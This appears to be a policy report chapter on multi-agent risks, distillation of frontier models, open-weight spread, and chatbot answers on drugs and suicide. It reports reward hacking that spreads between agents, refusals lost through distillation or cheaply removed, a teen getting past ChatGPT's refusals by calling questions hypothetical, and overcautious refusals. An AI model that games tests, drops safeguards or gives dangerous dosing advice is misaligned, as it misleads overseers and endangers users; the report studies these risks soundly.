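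Many of the businesses consulted for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, had several agents by mid-2026 but rarely connected them on purpose. Staff reviewed the work of internal agents, and customer-facing agents had narrow tasks and strict limits. Programming was the exception, since commercial coding agents already divided work among several other agents. This fits Branwen's argument fairly well if companies remove people first where a computer can check the work.

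*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper that builds on Drexler, argues that general ability could plausibly first appear in a group of limited agents with complementary skills. If so, a developer that tested only individual agents would miss it.

### Small specialised models inside agents

Cost is another reason to build agents from limited models. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA, argues that most of an agent's work is narrow and repetitive, such as turning a request into a command in a fixed format. The paper defines a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough for one user, which in 2025 meant fewer than about 10 billion parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion, and retraining it for a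 task takes only a few hours on a graphics processor. The researchers would use small models by default and call a large one only for steps that need broader reasoning.

The researchers looked at three open-source agents and estimated that small models could reliably handle 40, 60 and 70 percent of the requests that these agents send to large models. These estimates are judgements based on what the agents do, and the researchers did not report testing them by replacing the models. They also concede that it is still unclear whether large, central services would be cheaper because of their scale.

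NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the question, and the paper cites the company's own small models and software among its evidence. But NVIDIA also sells the chips that large models run on, so it could profit either way. The 2025 survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* makes the same recommendation and reserves large models for the hardest cases, including safety-critical judgements.

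If developers follow this advice, the provider of a hosted frontier model will see less of what its customers' agents do. For the agent with the 60 percent estimate, the provider would receive only four in ten requests. Those would include much of the planning, which may reveal a project's purpose better than the routine steps. But the provider could no longer follow a task from start to finish, and the small models handling the rest might be running on someone's own computer.

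### Faults that appear in groups

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that people could misuse models in combination even when each model was safe by itself. The models in that study are long out of date. Later work supports the general point but doesn't establish how large the effect is with current models. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, describes how individually safe agents can fail together. For example, truthful reports from several agents can lead a group to a false belief.

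*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that agents which are provably safe alone can be unsafe as a group. The cycling club's systems illustrate how this is possible. The code writer can't run programs and the scheduler can't write them, but together they can create a new program and run it. The proof doesn't show how often such combinations cause harm.

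Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured one group fault, cheating on tests, in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting an agent again in each round. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its program expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to report a task they couldn't complete. Agents cheated if they made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing in the answer it expected. In many of the experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

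The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which Vaid used for about four fifths of the agents. The results come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No work by other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted but later reversed by an audit | 68% |
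| A teammate's cheat, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

Cheating also spread when nothing had a label. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that cheated in every round. The share of cheaters among the others rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

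A developer that tested this model alone would therefore expect it to cheat about once in 14 attempts, while a customer who ran it in a team might see it cheat nearly every time. But 30 of 68 lone agents also cheated when Vaid told them that the system accepts any program that passes the visible tests. The group seems to have mattered largely because it gave agents a similar signal of approval and an example that worked.

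A tester could find this fault by showing one agent the kind of record it would later receive from others. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) holds that tests of single agents cannot predict the dangers of groups, which is too strong a claim for this fault.

This failure also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The networks were copies of one general-purpose model, so the experiments don't show whether a team of different specialised systems would behave the same way.

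Two reports describe similar cases outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a cheat that spread through a shared library of accepted proofs. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes misbehaviour that spread through a message board that agents used. It cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already exploring ways to cheat, so the messages may have had less influence than they appeared to.

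### Checking the parts and their connections

Separate parts also make some safety measures easier. The cycling club can read every message that passes between its four systems. It can switch off the scheduler to stop the project and still use the other three systems, or it can require a member to approve each new program before the scheduler runs it. If a single model did all the work internally, the club would have fewer points at which to inspect it.

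Reid and colleagues describe customer-service systems in which one component passes a customer's question to a specialist component along with the whole original request. Often only one of the components is active at a time. This design leaves little room for misunderstanding but makes the system less flexible.

Vaid's results suggest that it is better to check work before other agents can see it. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that then saw a cheat copied the behaviour, because the record still displayed it. After an honest agent posted a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82 percent if it had already marked the cheat as accepted.

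Replacing an agent between tasks may also help. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation. When fresh agents took over with only written notes, 39 percent cheated, close to the 32 percent among agents whose first problem had come with an empty record.

These measures help an owner who wants the system to behave safely, but they do much less against deliberate misuse, because the person who connects the parts also controls the connections. The maker of one part can refuse a request or close an account, but it can't read messages between the other parts or switch them off.

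### Who could test a whole system

Anyone testing a whole system has to specify its models, their versions, and the tools and permissions each model has. Four roles with ten candidate models each already allow 10,000 combinations. Testers would also need to run the system in a simulated setting where mistakes do no damage, plant faults deliberately, and log every message so that they could trace a failure to its origin.

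Testers would have to repeat their tests of a combination when a part changed. Jones and colleagues recommend testing combinations for as long as a model is in use, because any new release could create new risks. To see how much protection a restriction adds, testers could run the same system with the unrestricted model, the restricted one and the best available substitute.

Even extensive testing can't guarantee safety. Franco and Gershenson consider a tester who can only observe an agent's responses. In the worst case, the tester must try every situation the agent can reach, because the agent might do something dangerous in the one left out. For a memory with *L* entries that can each take *k* values, there can be *k*<sup>*L*</sup> + *L* − 1 such situations. With 100 entries and two values, that is more than 10<sup>30</sup>. Many real systems may be easier to check, but testers will still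 have to choose the combinations and situations that matter most.

An organisation can test a system of agents without having built any part of it. Reid and colleagues distinguish these systems by who governs the agents. An organisation that runs every agent can test the whole system, even if it bought the parts from different companies. When agents from several organisations meet on a shared platform, the platform's operator could require logs and joint tests from participants. On the open internet nobody can impose such requirements, and protection depends largely on standards that participants adopt voluntarily.

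Someone who combines models to misuse them won't submit the result for testing, so others would have to build the likely combinations first. A frontier developer could test its own model together with the leading open-weight models. Government bodies such as AISI and CAISI are better placed to combine hosted models from competing companies, because they already test models from several developers. They would need common methods to compare their results. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind's paper ends by calling for benchmarks, test environments and governance standards for whole systems.

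## Small and distilled models deployed with little oversight

Many of the small models that developers build into agents get part of their ability through distillation from a larger model. Distillation requires only the larger model's answers, not its weights, so an ability that a provider offers only under supervision can reappear in models that nobody supervises.

### How distillation works

A developer first chooses an ability, such as fixing code, and writes thousands of requests that call for it. The developer sends these requests to the large model and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. It then discards the wrong or useless answers and trains another model on the rest.

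This training proceeds one token at a time. The new model receives a request and the beginning of a saved answer, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the new model assigned to the token that the large model actually produced. The penalty is 1.61 at *p* = 0.2 and 0.22 at *p* = 0.8. The program adjusts the new model's parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and after millions of tokens the new model's answers are much more like the large model's.

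A company that distils its own model can also use the probabilities the large model gave to the tokens it didn't choose, so it gets more information from each answer. An outsider usually sees only the text, but can also have the large model grade the new model's attempts at a task, and then train the new model towards the kind of attempt that scored well.

The abilities a distilled model picks up depend on what its developer asked the original model for. A model trained on programming answers gets better at programming but picks up little medical knowledge. A small model also has fewer parameters to store facts in, so it tends to come closest to the original on narrow tasks.

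A large model's refusals can easily get lost when a small model is trained on its answers. Suppose a developer sends the large model 100,000 programming requests and it declines 300. The developer will probably delete those 300 answers because they contain no code, which leaves the small model with no examples of refusal to imitate. The small model also doesn't get the provider's filters, because they are separate programs.

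### The distillation of Claude through false accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 false accounts. Anthropic did not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and the campaigns also broke its terms of service.

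| Company | Exchanges | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, versions of politically sensitive answers that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and use of tools by agents, programming, data analysis, image recognition |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming by agents, use and coordination of tools |

The companies gained access to Claude through resellers, who open large numbers of accounts, sell access to them and replace any that Anthropic closes. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The 16 million exchanges averaged roughly 700 for each of the 24,000 accounts, which one busy programmer could produce. Individual requests could also look harmless, such as Anthropic's example, which asks Claude to act as an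 expert data analyst. The campaigns stood out because tens of thousands of similar requests, from hundreds of coordinated accounts, concerned the same ability.

Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

In this case, a lot of use continued despite the regional restriction. The restriction may even have made the companies harder to notice, because a customer with a contract would have had accounts in its own name. But selling Claude in China would probably not have prevented the distillation. The companies wanted to collect training data for competing models, which Anthropic's terms prohibited, so they would have had a reason to hide anyway.

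Anthropic based its accusations on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It did not publish the underlying records, and its announcement includes no reply from the three developers. Anthropic also competes with them and used the case to argue for controls on chip exports, so it had an interest in making the accusations. Others have made similar accusations. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest answers. In September, three American security agencies accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies may have relied partly on the American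 developers' records, so their advisory may not be wholly independent confirmation.

The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would not support that on their own. If they averaged 2,000 tokens, they totaled 300 million tokens, while developers train large models on trillions. But a small amount of well-chosen material can have a large effect late in training, and the agencies also counted exchanges with GPT, Gemini and Grok.

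### Do safeguards pass on along with abilities?

Anthropic argues that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible given how distillation works, but the company published no tests of it. A good test would send the same dangerous requests to the original model and to the new model before and after distillation. Without the results from before distillation, a tester couldn't tell whether distillation had weakened the new model's refusals or the model had never had any.

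Models from the accused companies differ in how often they refuse. Kimi K3, from Moonshot, helped government testers write exploits without objecting, but Z.ai's GLM-5.3 refused roughly 95 percent of the time in an assessment that the chairs of two House committees cited in November. Some of those refusals may have carried over through distillation, but Z.ai more likely trained the model to refuse, as any developer can after distillation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of the chairs' report, lowering the refusal rate to between 3 and 6 percent cost an estimated $4,400. Whether refusals survive distillation therefore makes little difference in the long run for an open-weight model, because users can cheaply remove them afterwards.

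Safeguards on the original model may also keep some abilities from passing to the distilled one. In July the American government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3. Kimi K3 did well on general tests but scored 32.2 percent at writing browser exploits, compared with 76.2 percent for the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's filters could explain the gap, because they block advanced hacking requests and would have left Moonshot few answers to collect on that subject. This is possible, but Moonshot may also have put little effort into training the model to hack.

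Even if the explanation is right, the protection did not last long. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits about a month after Kimi K3's weights came out, and the agencies accuse Z.ai of distillation as well. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to general progress in programming and reasoning, which are among the abilities the distillers were after. A filter on hacking answers can therefore delay the spread of hacking ability, but it probably can't stop a company from gaining that ability if it has collected enough ordinary programming answers.

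### How far open-weight models have spread

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best hosted model in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, it counted the days from when a hosted model on sale to the public first reached the same score to the release of the open model's weights.

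| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

The lag of the best open-weight model grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days on 4 November and 93 days on 3 December. The figures don't show a steady narrowing, since Llama 3.1 was about as close in 2024 as Kimi K3.1 Pro was in 2026. They also leave out models that companies had finished but not released, so the lag behind the best models in existence is longer. Other estimates are somewhat higher. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate of four months, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives six to seven months for hacking.

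American companies have adopted these models quickly. On 20 November 2026 the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and of the House's select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation, which found that Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads on the leading site for open models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

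IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely businesses use such models. Even a product's customers may not know which model it uses. Anysphere built the main model of its programming tool Cursor on one from Moonshot, and this became public only when an outside developer recognised the Moonshot model.

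Open-weight models can be large, and they can be run under supervision. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 550 gigabytes even at half a byte each, far more than a laptop's memory can hold. Many customers therefore pay a hosting company to run such models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for programmers had handled at the end of March. A host can monitor requests and close accounts even though it did not train the model.

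Oversight is weakest for models small enough to run at home. According to Gomes, when Alibaba released its Qwen3.5 family in February 2026, the smaller versions came with compressed copies and instructions for running them on people's own computers.

### Why compute thresholds miss small models

Lawmakers have mostly aimed their rules at large training runs. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and its developer then has extra duties unless it rebuts the presumption. A lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> is one factor in whether a model counts as general-purpose. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>.

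A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations needed to train a model as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this rule, a model with 27 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens would need about 6.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is about two thirds of the EU's higher threshold and less than a tenth of California's.

Distillation adds almost nothing to a model's total training compute. Suppose MiniMax's 13 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens and a developer trained this 27-billion-parameter model on all of them. That would take about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, less than a two-thousandth of the EU's higher threshold. The same problem arises when somebody removes a model's refusals. Gomes points out that EU guidelines give a person who modifies a model the duties of a provider only if the change is significant, and removing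 safeguards takes very little compute.

The California threshold could also miss frontier models. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, credits better algorithms and no longer considers training compute a sufficient indicator of a model's ability. Anthropic had earlier told the AI writer Ethan Mollick, whom Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10<sup>26</sup> model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

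backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that would monitor large computing clusters. If a frontier model needs less computing than expected, a group can train a dangerous one on a cluster too small for inspectors to watch. One reply pointed out that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish had written only of "most" Claude models, so the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded 10<sup>26</sup>.

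Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs. McCandlish acknowledged that this could affect the company more than most of its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The change would cover more hosted Claude models but not the 27-billion-parameter model in the example. Willison was running a Qwen model of that size on a laptop in November 2026. A threshold low enough to cover the 27-billion-parameter model would also cover many models that pose little danger.

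Rules about how people use a model could cover more cases than rules about training. The House chairs recommend a standard for recording where a model came from and a list of the AI components in each product. With these in place, Cursor's customers would have known from the start that it used Moonshot's model. But the list would only work for companies willing to comply, and it would not affect a copy that a criminal runs privately on a laptop.

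### How much of the spread comes from restriction?

Small models would have spread even if no developer had restricted anything, because they are cheap, fast and private. Frontier companies routinely distil their own models into less expensive versions to sell. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to a figure Gomes cites. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the reduction in running costs, excluding savings from cheaper hardware, to this kind of distillation.

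In the House investigation, the chairs also found that businesses choose Chinese models because they are inexpensive, easy to customise and nearly as good as American ones. Blocked access does not appear to have been the main reason, since Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere are American companies that could have bought access to American models. Requests to summarise support calls will also seldom be refused.

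Price is only part of the explanation. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that this was half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as GPT-6.1 Sol. A customer who cared only about price could have gone to OpenAI, but OpenAI would not have supplied the weights, which a company needs to modify a model freely or to keep all its data on its own servers.

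In this sense restriction matters, because American developers keep the weights of their best models to themselves, and companies that want weights turn to Chinese models. But if Anthropic or OpenAI published their weights, many of these companies would replace one private copy with a more capable one, and there would be as many unmonitored copies as before.

Refusals probably account for little of the spread. They were rare in Pasch's data, and the altered models that Sokhansanj counted had, combined, only about as many downloads as one standard Qwen model. A reasonable guess is that refusals and limits on access explain less than a tenth of all private copies. The share is likely to be much higher among people who intend harm, so restriction could still explain a considerable part of the damage done with these copies.

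### Weak models in many copies

A small model is less useful to an attacker than a frontier model, but no provider can stop the attacker from trying to misuse it. The hypothetical figures below show how these two effects can balance.

| | Hosted frontier model | Small private models |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1 service | 200,000 |
| Harmful attempts a month | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Attempts that get past safeguards | 50 | 2,000 |
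| Successful attempts | 10 (1 in 5) | 40 (1 in 50) |
| Damage per success | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected damage a month | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |

The small models produce four times as many successful attacks as the hosted model but less than half the damage. Each attempt does $1,000 of damage on average with the hosted model and $200 with a small one, so the relative harm is 0.2. An attacker who switches to a small model does less harm, even though no one monitors its use.

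If there were a million copies and people misused them at the same rate, the damage would rise to $2 million a month. The rate would probably fall, though, because an attacker needs only one copy and most of the additional ones would go to people with ordinary uses. Better small models are a more serious concern. If one attempt in ten succeeded instead of one in fifty, the damage would also reach $2 million a month, with no new copies or attackers. The relative harm would then be one, so pushing attackers from the hosted model to the small ones would no longer reduce harm.

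Nobody knows the real figures. The House chairs point to South Korea, where an attacker breached several of the largest banks in late September and early October, reportedly with a free Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model. But Epoch AI found in early October that American adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents than in June, when Claude Fable 5 came out. That finding concerns individuals, so it would not show a rise in attacks on companies, and it predates a report by the UK's cyber security agency of a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks.

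Many copies of a model can also cause unintended harm. If one in 10,000 of the Airbnb assistant's answers were seriously wrong, that would be eight a day. Airbnb can look for these errors in its records, but nobody may ever see the mistakes of a model that runs offline on a phone. A fault in the original model also carries over to the products built on it. For example, researchers cited by the House chairs found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a request mentions a politically sensitive topic.

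Because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, each company using it has to learn of such a fault, find which of its products contain the model and replace it. DoorDash told the investigators that it could replace models almost immediately for most uses but might need six months for one embedded in a larger system.

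## Chatbot questions about drugs and self-harm: refusal or safer-use information

A chatbot that declines to explain how to take a drug more safely can't stop the person from taking it. Refusing may prevent harm if the person reconsiders, but it may also deprive them of a warning that would have prevented an overdose. Health workers faced a similar choice before chatbots existed and have decades of evidence on what happens when they help people who keep using drugs.

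### Harm reduction and needle exchange

Harm reduction means limiting the damage from a risky behaviour among people who will not or cannot stop. aidsmap's *Harm reduction*, a guide from an HIV information service, stresses that people do not have to give up drugs to get this help. Examples include supervised rooms for drug use, services that test what a drug contains, and take-home naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses.

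Needle exchange is one of the best-studied examples. People who inject drugs can catch HIV and hepatitis C from shared needles, so exchange programmes hand out sterile ones and collect used ones. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Aspinall and colleagues found 58 percent less HIV transmission among people who used the programmes when they pooled six of the better studies. Across all twelve studies the reduction was 34 percent, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

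The evidence on hepatitis C is weaker. In *Effectiveness of needle and syringe Programmes in people who inject drugs*, Fernandes, Cary and colleagues (2017) examined existing reviews and found that the programmes reduced HIV but had mixed results for hepatitis C. Hepatitis C spreads more easily than HIV, including through other shared equipment, so clean needles prevent less of it. *The Cost-Effectiveness of HIV/STI Prevention in High-Income Countries with Concentrated Epidemic Settings* cites American programmes that had little effect on hepatitis C and an Australian study projecting that programmes there would prevent many infections.

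In a 2004 review for the World Health Organization, Wodak and Cooney found no persuasive evidence that free needle programmes led people to start injecting, to inject more often or to continue for longer. Critics had feared that the programmes would encourage drug use.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants chatbots to give safer-use information, but chatbots can give wrong advice, whereas a sterile needle works no matter who hands it over. Needle exchanges also mostly serve people who already inject, while anyone can use a chatbot, including a curious 15-year-old who has never taken a drug. The finding that needle exchange did not increase drug use may therefore not carry over to chatbots.

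### How accurate are chatbots' answers about drugs?

A chatbot asked about drugs can refuse, redirect the person to a doctor or helpline, give information that lowers the danger, or combine these responses. It can give useful information without saying how much to take, such as the warning signs of an overdose, when to call an ambulance and where to get a drug tested. Phoenix Mohawk Kellye, a harm-reduction educator, calls it a misconception that people in the field can safely give dosing advice.

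Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of such answers, *HRIPBench*. They took 2,160 questions and answers from four harm-reduction sources and put the questions to 11 models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and two medical models.

| Type of question | Number | Result when models relied on their own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about safety | 1,638 | 59 to 89 percent correct, depending on the model |
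| Questions with a number as the answer, such as how soon an effect begins | 372 | Often less than 60 percent correct |
| How risky it is to mix two substances | 150 | Models usually overestimated the risk but sometimes severely underestimated it |

Refusals were a small problem in this test. Ten of the 11 models gave a usable answer to more than 95 percent of the questions. But the instructions for the yes-or-no questions identified the topic as harm reduction. Ordinary users don't write such instructions, so a public chatbot might refuse more often.

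Most of the mistakes on yes-or-no questions were too cautious. GPT-4.1's yes answers matched the sources 96 percent of the time, but it also answered no to 22 percent of the questions for which the answer in the sources was yes. The specialised model OpenBio-70B answered no to nearly everything and got only 59 percent right. Excessive caution can also be harmful, because someone who knows from experience that one warning was exaggerated may ignore the next.

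Severe underestimates of risk were rarer. In one case, o4-mini rated a mixture two risk levels below the source's rating of dangerous. When Wang and colleagues gave the models relevant passages from the harm-reduction sources, these errors disappeared, though milder underestimates became more common. The best models then answered about 95 percent of the yes-or-no questions correctly. Numerical answers improved but were still inadequate, which is a good reason for a chatbot to leave out doses even when it discusses the drug.

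The quality of the advice a refused person gets depends heavily on where they go next. Choo, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models*, scored four models on questions about one way to make injecting drugs less dangerous and about local services. The hosted models, Gemini 2.5 Flash (87 percent) and ChatGPT-4o (77 percent), scored far higher than the open-weight models, a distilled DeepSeek R1 (22 percent) and Llama 4 (18 percent).

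If ChatGPT refuses and the person turns to one of these open-weight models, the advice is likely to be worse. The gap may be smaller for general questions, since a DeepSeek model of the same type answered 88 percent of HRIPBench's yes-or-no questions correctly. A model without internet access can hardly give current information about local services. All the models in both tests were out of date by late 2026.

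### The death of Sam Nelson

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student from California, died of an overdose in May 2025 after 18 months of asking ChatGPT about drugs. The news site SFGate made the case public in January 2026, in a report that the AI Incident Database reproduces as *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026). Reporters had read the conversations, so parts of the story don't depend on the claims his parents later made in court.

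In November 2023 Nelson asked ChatGPT how much of a drug would have a strong effect, explaining that he had found little information online and did not want to take too much by accident. ChatGPT refused and told him to see a health professional. Nelson replied "Hopefully I don't overdose then" and closed the tab, according to Virdi in *ChatGPT's Drug Advice Under Scrutiny After Teen's Overdose*.

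Nelson came back, and over time ChatGPT began to answer. It suggested exact doses, discussed combinations and once encouraged him to take more for a stronger effect. He sometimes got past a refusal by calling his question hypothetical. On his last night, he asked whether a second drug would relieve the nausea from one he had already taken. ChatGPT warned him against adding alcohol but suggested an amount of the second drug. The toxicology report listed alcohol and both drugs.

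His parents sued OpenAI on 12 May 2026. They allege that the advice killed him and that OpenAI deliberately removed safety measures to keep users engaged, PPC Land (2026) reports. Their lawyers' press release, Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, also alleges that ChatGPT failed to recognise signs that he was dying and did not tell him to get medical help. The conversations show what ChatGPT wrote, but not why OpenAI designed the product as it did or whether Nelson would have lived if ChatGPT had answered differently.

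OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said Nelson had used a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, according to CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*. The company also said that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that its current safeguards are designed to identify distress and guide people to real help.

Supporters of refusal can point out that ChatGPT's first response in this case was its safest, and that its later answers encouraged the teenager. Supporters of safer-use information can reply that he wanted to avoid an overdose, that the refusal offered him only advice to see a professional, and that he didn't stop using drugs. But the later answers weren't harm reduction. A trained worker would not have encouraged him or suggested a second drug, and would probably have been worried by 18 months of such questions.

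The case is also clearer evidence of residual use than of switching. As far as the published conversations show, Nelson got his answers by returning to the product that had refused him, so a developer that counted only the first conversation would have recorded the refusal as a success.

### Why self-harm is different

Most people who take drugs don't want to be injured, so accurate information about the dangers helps them avoid injury. A person in a suicidal crisis may use the same kind of information to make an attempt more lethal, so safer-use advice has no place in a conversation about suicide methods. When a patient self-injures without wanting to die, clinicians sometimes discuss how to limit the damage until the patient can stop. They do this as part of continuing treatment, with a patient they know, which a chatbot can't reproduce.

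A bare refusal isn't the right answer when someone mentions suicidal thoughts. They may need help getting through the next few hours, contacting another person and keeping lethal means out of reach, and a chatbot can help with all of this without saying anything about suicide methods.

Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and colleagues tested in 2025 whether chatbots make this distinction. They wrote 30 questions about suicide, ranging from requests for general statistics to requests for specific instructions. Thirteen clinical psychologists and psychiatrists rated how risky a direct answer to each would be, and the researchers used the ratings to sort the questions into five risk levels. They then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, for 9,000 responses in total. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of this and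 similar studies, identifies the versions as GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The chatbots did well at both ends of the scale, except for Gemini at the low end. None of them directly answered the six questions in the highest category, and they usually referred the user to professionals, friends or a crisis line (FOX 29, *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions*). ChatGPT and Claude always answered the questions in the lowest category (HealthDay, 2025), but McBain told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that Gemini generally didn't answer, even when the risk was low.

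The problems arose at the intermediate risk levels. ChatGPT directly answered 78 percent of the high-risk questions, one level below the top, according to 404 Media, giving some people information that could help them hurt themselves. Yet the chatbots often hesitated when a question asked for therapeutic help, so some people who wanted support didn't get answers. Simply making ChatGPT refuse more would stop it from giving out the harmful information but might also lead it to withhold support from more people.

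The review found the same pattern in other work: chatbots judged extreme cases adequately but both overestimated and underestimated the risk in intermediate ones. In a study of fictional veterans, GPT-4o recommended hospital for all of them, regardless of urgency. Such advice doesn't help a person tell an emergency from a less urgent problem, even though it looks safe.

*Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) tested models on questions about eating disorders and found that none consistently refused risky requests. Some models began with a warning or a recommendation to see a specialist, then gave unsafe dietary advice. A program that searched only for warnings would have counted these answers as safe.

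### Long conversations and the Raine lawsuit

On 26 August 2025, the day the RAND study came out, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). They allege that ChatGPT coached him over months of conversation in planning his death. OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the court that November. It argued that he had misused the product in breach of its terms, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

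The number of referrals is a weaker defence than it may seem, because recommending help 100 times doesn't cancel any dangerous information the chatbot also provides. The referrals may even be evidence that the system had enough warning to change how it handled the whole conversation. The length of the record doesn't prove the parents' claim either, because a person in distress can use a chatbot heavily without the chatbot causing the distress.

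OpenAI has acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training can degrade as a conversation gets longer. This seriously limits RAND's results, because each of the 9,000 responses answered a single question. A chatbot that did well on RAND's test could still respond badly to someone who had been talking to it every night for months.

Researchers have begun to test longer exchanges. In *Assessing Generative AI Chatbots for Alcohol Misuse Support*, Uscher-Pines, Sousa and colleagues (2026) sent seven chatbots 25 messages each from a fictional person with a drinking problem, over seven simulated days. VERA-MH, a public test for suicide risk, rates whole simulated conversations. According to *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians who used its scoring guide agreed with one another fairly well (0.77, where researchers commonly require 0.70), and an automated judge mostly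 agreed with them, so developers could run the test on each new model without hiring clinicians every time. But a simulated week is much shorter than the 18 months in Nelson's case.

### Judging the answer instead of the question

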